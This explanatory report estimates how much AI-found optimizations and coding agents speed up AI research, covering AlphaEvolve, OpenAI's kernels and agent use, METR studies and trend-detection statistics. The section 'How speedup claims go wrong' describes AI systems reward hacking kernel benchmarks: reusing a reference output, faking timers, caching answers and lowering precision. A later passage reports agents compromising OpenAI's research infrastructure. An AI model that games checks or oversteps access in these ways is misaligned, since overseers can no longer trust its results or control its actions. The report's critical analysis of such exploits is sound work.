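If the figure is right, Amdahl's law implies that kernels accounted for at least 20% of the serving cost. If they accounted for all of it, they became 1.25 times as fast on average, and if they accounted for half, they became 1.67 times as fast. Such speedups are plausible, especially if engineers had not yet tuned many of the old kernels. OpenAI does not describe the baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved on finished expert work or an early working version.

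GPT-5.6 Sol also improved speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. This is faster than having the main model produce tokens one at a time, because each correct guess saves a slow step. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, then supervised the training. OpenAI reports that this raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

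Serving a model involves processing the user's input as well as generating tokens. If generation accounted for 70% of the cost, speeding it up by a factor of 1.15 would save about 9% of the total. If the gain is exactly 15%, the two improvements together equal at most 0.36 log-units. They would reach that maximum only if generation made up the entire cost and the gains did not overlap.

Both improvements, as OpenAI describes them, fit the definition of an AI-discovered optimization. OpenAI's work on load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, looks more like AI assistance, because the model helped engineers analyze traffic and test new ways of routing requests. OpenAI writes that load balancing "dramatically reduced" costs but gives no number, so the gain cannot be included in a total.

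Companies outside the AI industry have reported larger speedups. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, add that the system explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and that the gain applies to one training pipeline. Doubling the speed is a gain of 0.69 log-units for that pipeline, but it does not directly affect the cost of training leading language models.

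Klarna's gain was probably also this large because its original code left more room for improvement. Google employs specialists to tune Gemini's kernels, and they had found most of the easy savings before AlphaEvolve began. A company with fewer specialists is likely to have more savings left to find. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, reported a fourfold speedup in training and running its models of molecules. Similar speedups are unlikely at a leading AI laboratory.

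| Optimization | Reported gain | Scope | Baseline | Whole-system gain in log-units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | 0.7% of resources recovered | Google's whole fleet | Rule already in use | 0.007 |
| AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel rule | Kernel 1.23 times as fast | One kernel used in training | Rule written by experts | 0.010 of training time |
| AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention changes | Kernel 1.32 times as fast | One inference configuration on GPUs | Code already optimized by a compiler | Unknown |
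| AlphaEvolve's 2025 TPU circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | One arithmetic circuit | Highly optimized design | Probably near zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels | 20% lower cost | OpenAI's model serving | Not published | 0.22 of serving cost |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's draft model | More than 15% higher efficiency | Token generation | Not described | Unknown; 0.14 for generation alone |
| Klarna's use of AlphaEvolve | Twice the training speed | One training pipeline | Klarna's existing code | 0.69 for that pipeline |

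The entries in the last column should not be added together because they refer to different companies and different costs, such as training at Klarna and serving at OpenAI.

### The 48-multiplication result

AlphaEvolve also found a new way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. This discovery is unrelated to the Gemini saving, even though training a model consists largely of matrix multiplication.

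The ordinary method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. His method also works when each entry is itself a matrix. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

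Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves about 2%. For a larger matrix, a program can split it into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, apply the method, and then split each block in the same way. Each such level of recursion saves another 2% of the multiplications that remain:

$$\text{saving after } k \text{ levels} = 1 - \left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^k$$

Compared with Strassen's method, the new method saves 4.0% of multiplications with two levels of recursion and 11.6% with six, which is enough to divide a matrix with 4,096 rows into single numbers. AI chips generally use the ordinary method instead of Strassen's. Strassen's method saves 23% over the ordinary one, and programmers have been able to use it for more than 50 years.

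The count of multiplications also leaves out how much computation each one takes. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) doubted that the result had practical value because the method multiplies complex numbers, and each of those multiplications takes three ordinary ones. AI models mostly use real numbers, and he estimated that the method would need between 50 and 144 multiplications for real matrices.

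That objection soon weakened. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) found an equivalent method that needs no complex numbers. They credit Igor Kaporin with announcing a similar 48-multiplication result in 2024, although his version does require complex numbers.

The method with 48 multiplications still needs 315 additions and other simple operations, whereas the ordinary method needs only 48 additions. Trading multiplications for additions makes sense only when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying two blocks is then much more work than adding them. Even then, the chip has to move and store a lot of intermediate data for the additions.

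Fast methods also tend to accumulate larger rounding errors. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) present a version with smaller errors, but it needs about a fifth more operations than their version with the fewest. In the latest (July 2026) revision of their first paper, they describe removing the complex numbers as a first step toward showing the method is practical. A fast implementation would still have to limit temporary memory and use the chip's cache well. Google's 2025 and 2026 lists of AlphaEvolve's uses in its own systems do not include the method.

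The Gemini kernel has none of these problems, because it performs the same multiplications as before. A chip can keep only a small part of a large matrix in its fastest memory, so the kernel works on one tile at a time. Each tile has to fit in that memory, but if the tiles are too small, the chip fetches the same data repeatedly. AlphaEvolve's rule chooses better sizes, so the chip spends less time waiting for data.

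Even if a laboratory adopted the 48-multiplication method, the usual estimates of training compute would not reflect it, because they are calculated as if the chip used standard matrix multiplication.

### How speedup claims go wrong

Because an evaluator scores only what it measures, a program can sometimes get a high score without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. A well-known case is the "AI CUDA Engineer", which the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system wrote kernels for Nvidia chips, and the company claimed that they ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI.

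The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outsider had examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited flaws in the evaluation. According to an update to the news story *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana apologized, strengthened its tests and began revising its results.

The headline would have been misleading even if every kernel had been valid. According to the abstract of Sakana's original paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, the system improved 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x. The speedups of 50x or more came from a few operations. The median covers only the improved tasks, and including the other 64 would lower it.

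A bug in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks, made such cheating possible. *Kevin* (2025) explains that the test ran a correct reference program first and then let the new kernel reuse the same memory for its output. The right answer was still there, so a kernel could calculate only part of the result and pass. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system that distorted the timing by moving its work into a separate queue on the chip. The test reported an 18-fold speedup, although the calculation was no faster.

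These exploits are common enough to distort averages. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents (14.5% of the total). The most common exploit was to gain speed by calculating with less precise numbers than the task required. Other kernels replaced the timing functions with ones that reported false times, or saved the correct answer during the accuracy check and returned it during the speed test.

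A weak baseline can mislead even without cheating. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared AI-written kernels with a more realistic baseline, PyTorch with TF32 turned on, a faster number format that Nvidia chips support. The kernels of the best model, GPT-5.5, had an overall speedup of 1.43 against the original baseline but 0.88 against the realistic one, so they were slower overall than PyTorch. 28% of them also increased peak memory use, which a speedup figure doesn't measure.

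Each model in that test had one attempt at a kernel, while a system such as AlphaEvolve tries thousands of candidates and keeps the best. The result is weak evidence against the gains at Google and OpenAI, but it shows that a benchmark speedup can disappear when the baseline changes. More search doesn't remove this risk, because it also gives a system more chances to find a flaw in the test. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzes thousands of attempts by AI agents to optimize kernels and algorithms, and describes how agents can improve the score they see while doing no better, or worse, on more realistic tasks.

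The strongest company claims have some protection against false speedups. A speedup that exists only in a flawed timing test does not free any machines in a data center, so Google's measurements after deployment would have exposed a false gain in scheduling. For FlashAttention, Google checked each change on random inputs and had experts confirm that the final code was correct for every possible input. OpenAI says it verifies improvements on the whole system, and it built a tool to help check the kernels' arithmetic. Outsiders still have to trust the companies' measurements.

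Davis notes that Google DeepMind described the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve beat earlier results, but not the others it tried. The company also did not publish how much human time and computing the successes required. Both omissions make it hard to estimate how productive AlphaEvolve is.

The search can use as much computing as a small gain saves. Google DeepMind considers it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing evaluating one candidate. At that rate, a thousand candidates would take 100,000 hours, which equals a 1% saving on a training run of 10 million chip-hours if the search used the same chips. The search for the Gemini kernel's rule may have needed far less, and later training runs can reuse the rule, but the net saving should be calculated after subtracting the computing used to find it.

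### A checklist for reading a claim

1. Establish what the percentage measures. A kernel that is 23% faster has a factor of 1.23, but one that takes 23% less time has a factor of 1.30. Some percentages do not measure speed at all. Pebble, a company that used AlphaEvolve, reported a 56% reduction in the error of a model that predicts GPU performance, which does not make the GPUs 56% faster.
2. Find the component's share of the total time or cost, and apply Amdahl's law. If the company has not published the share, try several plausible values and record the whole-system gain as unknown.
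3. Identify the baseline. Well-tuned production code is the most informative comparison. A gain over a first draft, or over a standard library with its fast settings turned off, says little about progress.
4. Look for the typical result. "Up to" introduces the best case, and an average over successful attempts leaves out the failures.
5. Check that the new version does the same work, with the same precision and quality of output and without much more memory. Tests that the AI system could not see during its search are the best evidence.
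6. Compare the result with what the hardware can do. A kernel that already runs at 80% of the chip's maximum speed cannot become more than 1.25 times as fast. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes a guideline for this kind of check.
7. Prefer savings that the company measured on real work after deployment. A benchmark result shows only that a saving is possible.
8. Count each saving once, in the year it took effect. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, list the same scheduling and Gemini gains that Google had announced seven months earlier.
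9. Subtract the cost of the search where it is known, and ask whether the improvement would have happened anyway, as with the TPU circuit that other software also caught.
10. Convert the remaining saving into log-units with $-\ln(1 - \text{saving})$, and state which company, which stage and which resource it applies to.

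## Estimating what AI-written research code adds to research speed

Most of the code that AI systems write at a laboratory prepares data, launches experiments, draws charts or repairs broken tools. It improves efficiency only indirectly, by letting researchers test more ideas, a few of which end up in a model. Since this code has no directly measurable efficiency gain, an estimate of its effect has to start from how research works.

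### From code to a more efficient model

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. A laboratory then has to build the successful ideas into the training of its main models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also describes this last step. It covers how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps. OpenAI notes that a failure at any point can hold up the rest of the process.

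Suppose an agent writes the code for an experiment in ten minutes, and a researcher would have needed a day. The experiment still needs chips, and a laboratory has limited experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to do the final training of a model. If those chips are already busy, faster coding only lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run. The code also has to be right, since a bug that doesn't crash the program can produce a false result that someone later has to track down.

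More experiments don't bring proportionally more findings. A researcher who used to test three ideas a week probably picked the three most promising, so any extra ideas will be worse on average. Training the same model twice from different random starting points also gives slightly different scores, so a team that runs hundreds of experiments will see many small gains that are only noise. Repeating the experiments exposes these false gains but uses more compute.

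A real finding can still fail to improve the final model. Some methods that help a small model do little for a large one, and when a laboratory combines two methods that each save 10%, the savings may overlap. The only sure test is a large training run, and even the richest companies can afford only a few.

### How much work OpenAI's agents do

According to OpenAI, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. The total includes all agents running in parallel, including those launched by other agents. Until June, the agents' total running time had been below that of the human staff.

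Running time measures an agent's effort but is a poor measure of its results. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. Agents' contributions also don't add up the way people's do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that one agent can be as good as one human on some problems, but two agents are not as good as two humans.

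OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. The table lists its main figures for October beside earlier ones. The October figures are taken from the summary in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time, in eight-hour days | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 per researcher per day |
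| Median researcher's agent use, per day | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The dollar amounts value the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above its own costs. They can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure. Even with these limits, the growth is remarkable. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a recent pace consistent with the fourfold rise since August.

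The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring research itself. Among researchers who run experiments, it rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over that time, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without agents. If compute and experiments per researcher both doubled, we couldn't tell from those totals alone whether the agents,contributed nothing to the increase or made it possible for researchers to use the extra compute.

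Smaller signs suggest that agents remove some obstacles. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had run into technical trouble. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. However, high-level planning remained a minimal part of agents' output.

### What the success rates imply

OpenAI estimated success rates with an AI classifier that read the agents' sessions and judged the outcomes. Its September report excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. The rates describe tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of those tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention.

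An agent with a 46% success rate saves a researcher less than 46% of the time on a task if the researcher has to check every result and redo the failures by hand. For a three-hour task with half an hour of checking, the average is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, delegation takes longer than doing the task by hand. With instant checking, the speedup would be 1/0.54, or 1.85. Researchers can exceed that limit by repairing a failed attempt instead of starting again.

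Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. That failure rate is compatible with the 20% saving in serving costs that OpenAI credits to kernels written by GPT-5.6 Sol, because a system can fail most of the time and still deliver a large saving when an automatic test picks out the good kernels. The same failure rate is a much bigger burden when a person has to find the failures.

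### Choosing experiments and judging results

Since experiment compute is scarce, an agent that chooses better experiments could help more than one that writes code faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems, including selecting training data and training language models. In each attempt, the model under test decides which experiment to run next and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The 24 human experts had the same budget and coding agent, and models are compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

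The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

The quality of the models' final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both trends are possible because scores usually improve more slowly as an attempt goes on, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

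The multiplier of 2.3 probably overstates what a laboratory would gain. Each problem came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two older Claude models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models also handled noise worse than the strongest experts, who measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation. The test also leaves out choosing what to work on, since the problems were given.

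However, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so a laboratory could buy many more attempts or let the model think for longer. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified had a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so novelty matters less here than one might expect. On problems of this size, good researchers seem to combine and adapt known methods.

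*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update of November 20 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that models are still weak at judgment. METR has long tracked the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Task length is still growing rapidly where a program can check the answer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

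Designing an evaluation is ordinary AI research, so this failure is directly relevant to the question, unlike the philosophy test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that such work remains hard for agents. The paper describes its findings as tentative and mentions plans for a larger sample.

### Why self-reported speedups need checking

For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what its best agents were worth to them. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access. Taken literally, this answer means 60 people with agents do the work of 100 without them, which makes each person 1.67 times as productive.

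METR's randomized trial in 2025 is the main reason to distrust such answers. Experienced developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly decided when they could use AI. The tools of early 2025 slowed them by 19%, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats, yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster. The slowdown is almost no evidence about agents in late 2026, which are far more capable, but the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured still matters.

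METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes two problems that have made the trial hard to repeat. Developers kept tasks out of the study when they expected AI to speed them up, so the remaining tasks were those where AI helped least. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to measure. If a developer finishes four tasks in parallel in four hours, each takes four hours by the clock, although the developer averages one task an hour.

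Self-reported speedups can therefore be too high while the estimate from a trial of this kind is too low. An average over developers could also be a poor measure of the effect on research, where a few results account for much of the progress. A large speedup for a handful of productive people would help a laboratory even if most of their colleagues gained little.

### From faster labor to a faster trend

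Suppose agents make 30% of research labor ten times as fast. Amdahl's law applies to people's working time just as it does to chips, so labor as a whole becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{0.7 + 0.3/10} = 1.37$$

times as productive. To get from there to a trend, we need an assumption about how labor and experiment compute combine. A common choice in economics is

$$R = R_0 \times L^{a} \times K^{1-a}$$

where $R_0$ is the old rate of progress in log-units a year, $R$ is the new one, $K$ is the factor by which experiment compute changes, and $a$ is the weight of labor, between 0 and 1.

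A threefold yearly trend is 1.10 log-units. If progress depended only on labor, $a$ would be 1, and the new rate would be 1.37 × 1.10 = 1.51 log-units, or about 4.5-fold a year. If labor and compute matter equally and compute is fixed, the rate is multiplied by only the square root of 1.37, or 1.17, which gives 1.29 log-units, or about 3.6-fold a year. The next table shows results for other inputs.

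| Share of labor affected | Speedup of that share | Labor productivity | Yearly gain, labor alone | Yearly gain, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10× | 1.10 | 3.3× | 3.2× |
| 30% | 1.85× | 1.16 | 3.6× | 3.3× |
| 30% | 10× | 1.37 | 4.5× | 3.6× |
| 30% | Instant | 1.43 | 4.8× | 3.7× |
| 50% | 10× | 1.82 | 7.4× | 4.4× |

Beyond a tenfold speedup, the share of labor that AI speeds up matters much more than further gains in speed. The best available evidence on that share comes from Anthropic, which estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. The estimate weights each task by how long people would work on it, as the formula requires. But it partly relies on Claude's own ratings, and "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, as The Rundown AI explains.

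A tenfold speedup is harder to defend. At OpenAI's October success rate for tasks of two to four hours, the speedup would be at most 1.85 times if researchers redid the failed tasks themselves (second row of the table). A tenfold speedup is more plausible for routine tasks where agents rarely fail.

The formula also assumes that researchers can spend the time they save on the other 70% of the work. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. "Fixed" compute means that compute grows just as it would have without agents, so OpenAI's chip purchases don't count as a contribution from AI.

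Nobody has measured well how much labor and compute each contribute to research speed. Weighting them equally seems a better starting point than counting labor alone, because OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The true effect could be even smaller than equal weights imply, since additional code may add almost nothing if every chip is already running a worthwhile experiment.

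It could also be larger, if agents get more out of each experiment. Replacing the fixed $K$ of 1 with TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3 raises the equal-weights estimate from 3.6-fold to about 7-fold a year. That would require agents to choose all the experiments, and to choose as well in large parallel projects as on one chip. Neither condition is likely to hold yet, but the size of the increase is a reason to pay at least as much attention to progress in choosing experiments as to the volume of code.

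Finally, the formula describes a lasting change of pace, which agents may not provide. Based on "a very loose reading of the evidence", *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* estimates that, as of March 2026, agents contribute the equivalent of about a month of professional effort to an optimization problem. They then stop making progress until a better model or better supporting software arrives. If so, only a steady succession of stronger agents would change the pace of research lastingly.

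### How large the effect is now

Toner and colleagues write that some observers see AI's use in AI research as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see only researchers with a new tool.

The strongest evidence for a material speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that speeding up progress this much is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

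Under the formula, with labor and compute weighted equally and compute fixed, a 1.7-fold pace requires labor to become 1.7², or 2.9, times as productive. Agents would have to make 73% of all research labor ten times as fast. Even if only labor mattered, they would have to speed up 46% of it that much, well above the 26% of work that Claude led in August. Claude's share may have grown a good deal by October, and agents may also save compute. If these don't explain the gap, METR's estimate is too high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

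Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work at OpenAI and Google contradicts the more dramatic forecasts. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that in September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length that OpenAI's internal data support, about 12 minutes. People inside OpenAI also complain of "AI slop" and poor research judgment, and credit humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

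These are good reasons to doubt forecasts that depend on agents working alone for days, but weaker reasons to doubt that agents speed up research today. A researcher can benefit from an agent that fails half the time if its failures are quick to spot. Some of the tasks that agents failed may also have been impossible for anyone.

If agents now affect about 30% of research labor, it is plausible, based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's task data, that they speed up research by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. This overlaps with the lower part of METR's range. A factor of 1.7 or more is possible, but it would require either a much larger share of automated work or large savings in experiment compute.

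### The delay before a released model

Before a finding reaches a released model, researchers have to confirm it at larger scale, wait for the next major training run, complete that run, and then do post-training and safety tests. OpenAI's interviews are consistent with such a delay. Staff credited humans with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key pre-training insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

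Safety measures can delay work on the most advanced models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Further restrictions on Astra-class models followed in August, and those models' share of the chips fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so other research continued.

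Suppose that research sped up at the start of July 2026, soon after agents' running time overtook human labor at OpenAI, and that its pace rose from 1.10 to 1.29 log-units a year, as in the equal-weights example. If findings take six months to reach a released model, the speedup would not appear in public benchmarks before January 2027. By the end of June 2027, models would be 0.09 log-units, or about 10%, more efficient than the old trend predicts. Inference can become more efficient much sooner, because a company can install a faster kernel without training a new model.

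## Comparing the gains with the trend and finding the smallest visible change

The size of a gain is easiest to picture as the time the trend takes to produce the same improvement.

$$\text{days of progress} = 365 \times \frac{\text{gain in log-units}}{\text{yearly trend in log-units}}$$

If efficiency triples every year, it rises by 1.10 log-units a year. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time is 0.010 log-units, which is under 1% of a year's progress, or about 3 days. Google's scheduling rule, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources, equals about 2 days of progress. The next table adds OpenAI's two inference gains and shows how these equivalents change with the assumed trend.

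| Gain | Log-units | Days at 3-fold a year | Days at 10-fold a year | Days at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of Google's fleet recovered | 0.007 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1% less training time for Gemini | 0.010 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 15% more efficient token generation at OpenAI | 0.14 | 46 | 22 | 20 |
| 20% lower serving cost at OpenAI | 0.22 | 74 | 35 | 32 |

The 3-fold column compares the inference gains with the fall in prices after removing hardware gains, and the 13-fold column compares them with the fall in customers' lowest costs from all causes. The 46-day figure would fall to 32 days if generating tokens made up only 70% of serving costs.

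These figures compare only sizes. The Gemini kernel's "three days" means that it saved about the same share of chip-hours as three days of progress at that pace would save, but a trend in training compute would not include that saving.

Matching a threefold trend would take about 109 separate 1% savings a year, and matching a tenfold one would take 229. Raising a trend from threefold to fourfold takes only 0.29 log-units a year, or 29 such savings, but that is still a new 1% saving every 13 days on top of everything that people already find. If each saving were as large as OpenAI's 20%, five a year would match the whole threefold trend in inference.

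### Why announced gains don't add up

The sum of the announced gains, in log-units, would be hard to interpret even if every claim were true and applied to the same resource.

Some gains overlap. Suppose two changes to a training run each save 5% when engineers test them separately, and both work by reducing the time chips wait for data. With the first change in place, there is less waiting left to remove, so the second might save only 1%. The separately measured gains add up to 0.103 log-units, but the combined gain is 0.061.

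Gains also expire. The best way to split a matrix multiplication into tiles depends on how much fast memory the chip has, so a rule tuned for one generation of chips may be useless on the next. If AI systems find 0.10 log-units of savings every year and each saving lasts two years, their total contribution reaches 0.20 and stops growing. From the third year on, new savings only replace expired ones, so the trend returns to its old slope even though new discoveries are still being announced.

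Companies choose which gains to announce, so the announced total could be higher or lower than the true one. They rarely publish failed searches or savings too small to be interesting, and they are more likely to announce a gain that looked unusually large in testing than one that looked small. They also have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret.

The hardest correction is for savings that people or existing tools would soon have found anyway. Many software libraries, for example, include an autotuner, a program that tries a range of settings and keeps the fastest. For a set of savings $g_1, g_2, \dots$ in log-units, the lasting contribution is roughly

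$$\sum_i g_i (1 - q_i) + h$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that people or existing tools would have found saving $i$ anyway within the period studied, and $h$ is whatever the engineers discovered in the time that AI freed. With ten savings of 1% and a $q$ of 0.7 for each, the first term is 0.03 log-units instead of 0.10.

Nobody publishes $q$ or $h$, but a company could estimate $q$. It could set aside a random sample of kernels for engineers and autotuners, let AI systems work on the rest, and compare the two groups after six months. Without such an experiment, how hard people had already tried to improve something is a rough guide to its $q$. For the TPU circuit, $q$ is close to 1, since Google's ordinary design software found the same improvement. It should be much lower for a kernel that specialists had tuned for years and considered finished.

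### Why only a growing flow bends the trend

A single saving raises the trend line without changing its slope. A steady flow of savings soon becomes part of the slope, so the line bends only while the flow is growing. Even fast growth in the flow can be hard to see for years. In the next example, improvements made by people add 1.10 log-units every year, and the flow of AI-discovered savings doubles every year.

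| Year | AI-discovered savings (log-units) | Total progress (log-units) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 3.1× |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.14 | 3.1× |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1.18 | 3.3× |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.26 | 3.5× |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.42 | 4.1× |

After five years, AI-discovered savings have made the technology 1.86 times as efficient as it would otherwise be. More than half of that improvement comes in the fifth year. In each of the first three years, the yearly gain is so close to threefold that ordinary noise in the data would hide the difference.

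### The smallest change of slope an analyst could see

Some models perform better than the trend line predicts for their date and others perform worse, because developers differ in skill and benchmarks are imperfect. This scatter determines how small a change in slope an analyst can distinguish from chance.

The usual way to fit a line is least squares, which minimizes the total squared distance between the line and the points. Let $s$ be the typical distance of a model from the line, in log-units, and let $t_i$ be the release date of model $i$, in years. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical error that scatter alone causes in the estimate, is

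$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average date. When $N$ models are evenly spaced over $T$ years, their average squared distance from the middle date is about $T^2/12$. The sum is then about $NT^2/12$, which gives

$$SE \approx \frac{s}{T}\sqrt{\frac{12}{N}}$$

A common rule is to take a change of slope seriously if it exceeds two standard errors, since scatter alone produces one that large only about 5% of the time. This example uses a scatter of 0.5 and 10 models a year, both chosen for illustration. A scatter of 0.5 means that a typical model's efficiency is above or below the line's prediction by a factor of 1.65.

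After one year, two standard errors are 2 × 0.5 × √(12/10), or 1.10 log-units a year, so a trend of threefold a year would have to become ninefold before we could be confident that it had changed. After two years there are 20 models and two standard errors are 0.39, so the trend would have to become about 4.4-fold. Doubling the wait reduces the standard error by a factor of 2.8 because it doubles the number of models and spreads them over twice the time.

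The next table gives the limit for other inputs. The figure in brackets is what a threefold trend would have to become.

| Scatter $s$ | Models a year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.22 (3.7×) | 0.08 (3.2×) | 0.04 (3.1×) |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.55 (5.2×) | 0.19 (3.6×) | 0.11 (3.3×) |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.55 (5.2×) | 0.19 (3.6×) | 0.11 (3.3×) |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.10 (9.0×) | 0.39 (4.4×) | 0.21 (3.7×) |
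| 0.5 | 5 | 1.55 (14×) | 0.55 (5.2×) | 0.30 (4.0×) |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2.19 (27×) | 0.77 (6.5×) | 0.42 (4.6×) |

Cleaner measurements help more than additional models do. Halving the scatter lowers the limit as much as quadrupling the number of models.

Even in the most favorable case in the table, a 1% saving every year would be invisible after three years. With a scatter of 0.5 and 10 models a year, AI systems would have to deliver about 39 extra 1% savings a year for two years to produce a visible change. A new saving every year as large as OpenAI's 20% would produce one after three years. So with data this noisy, AI could be contributing substantially even if the trend still looks straight.

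### Why the real limit is usually higher

The formula treats the old slope as known exactly. In practice an analyst estimates it from earlier models, and the two errors combine as

$$SE_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{old}}^2 + SE_{\text{new}}^2}$$

With two years of data on each side of the suspected change, the limit rises from 0.39 to 0.55 log-units, so a threefold trend would have to become 5.2-fold before the change was detectable. Four years of earlier data would bring the limit back down to 0.41. A change can therefore go undetected when the earlier record is short, however good the recent data are. Epoch AI had this problem when it tested four measures of capability for acceleration. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, did not, but it had only about one year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little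 power to detect a break.

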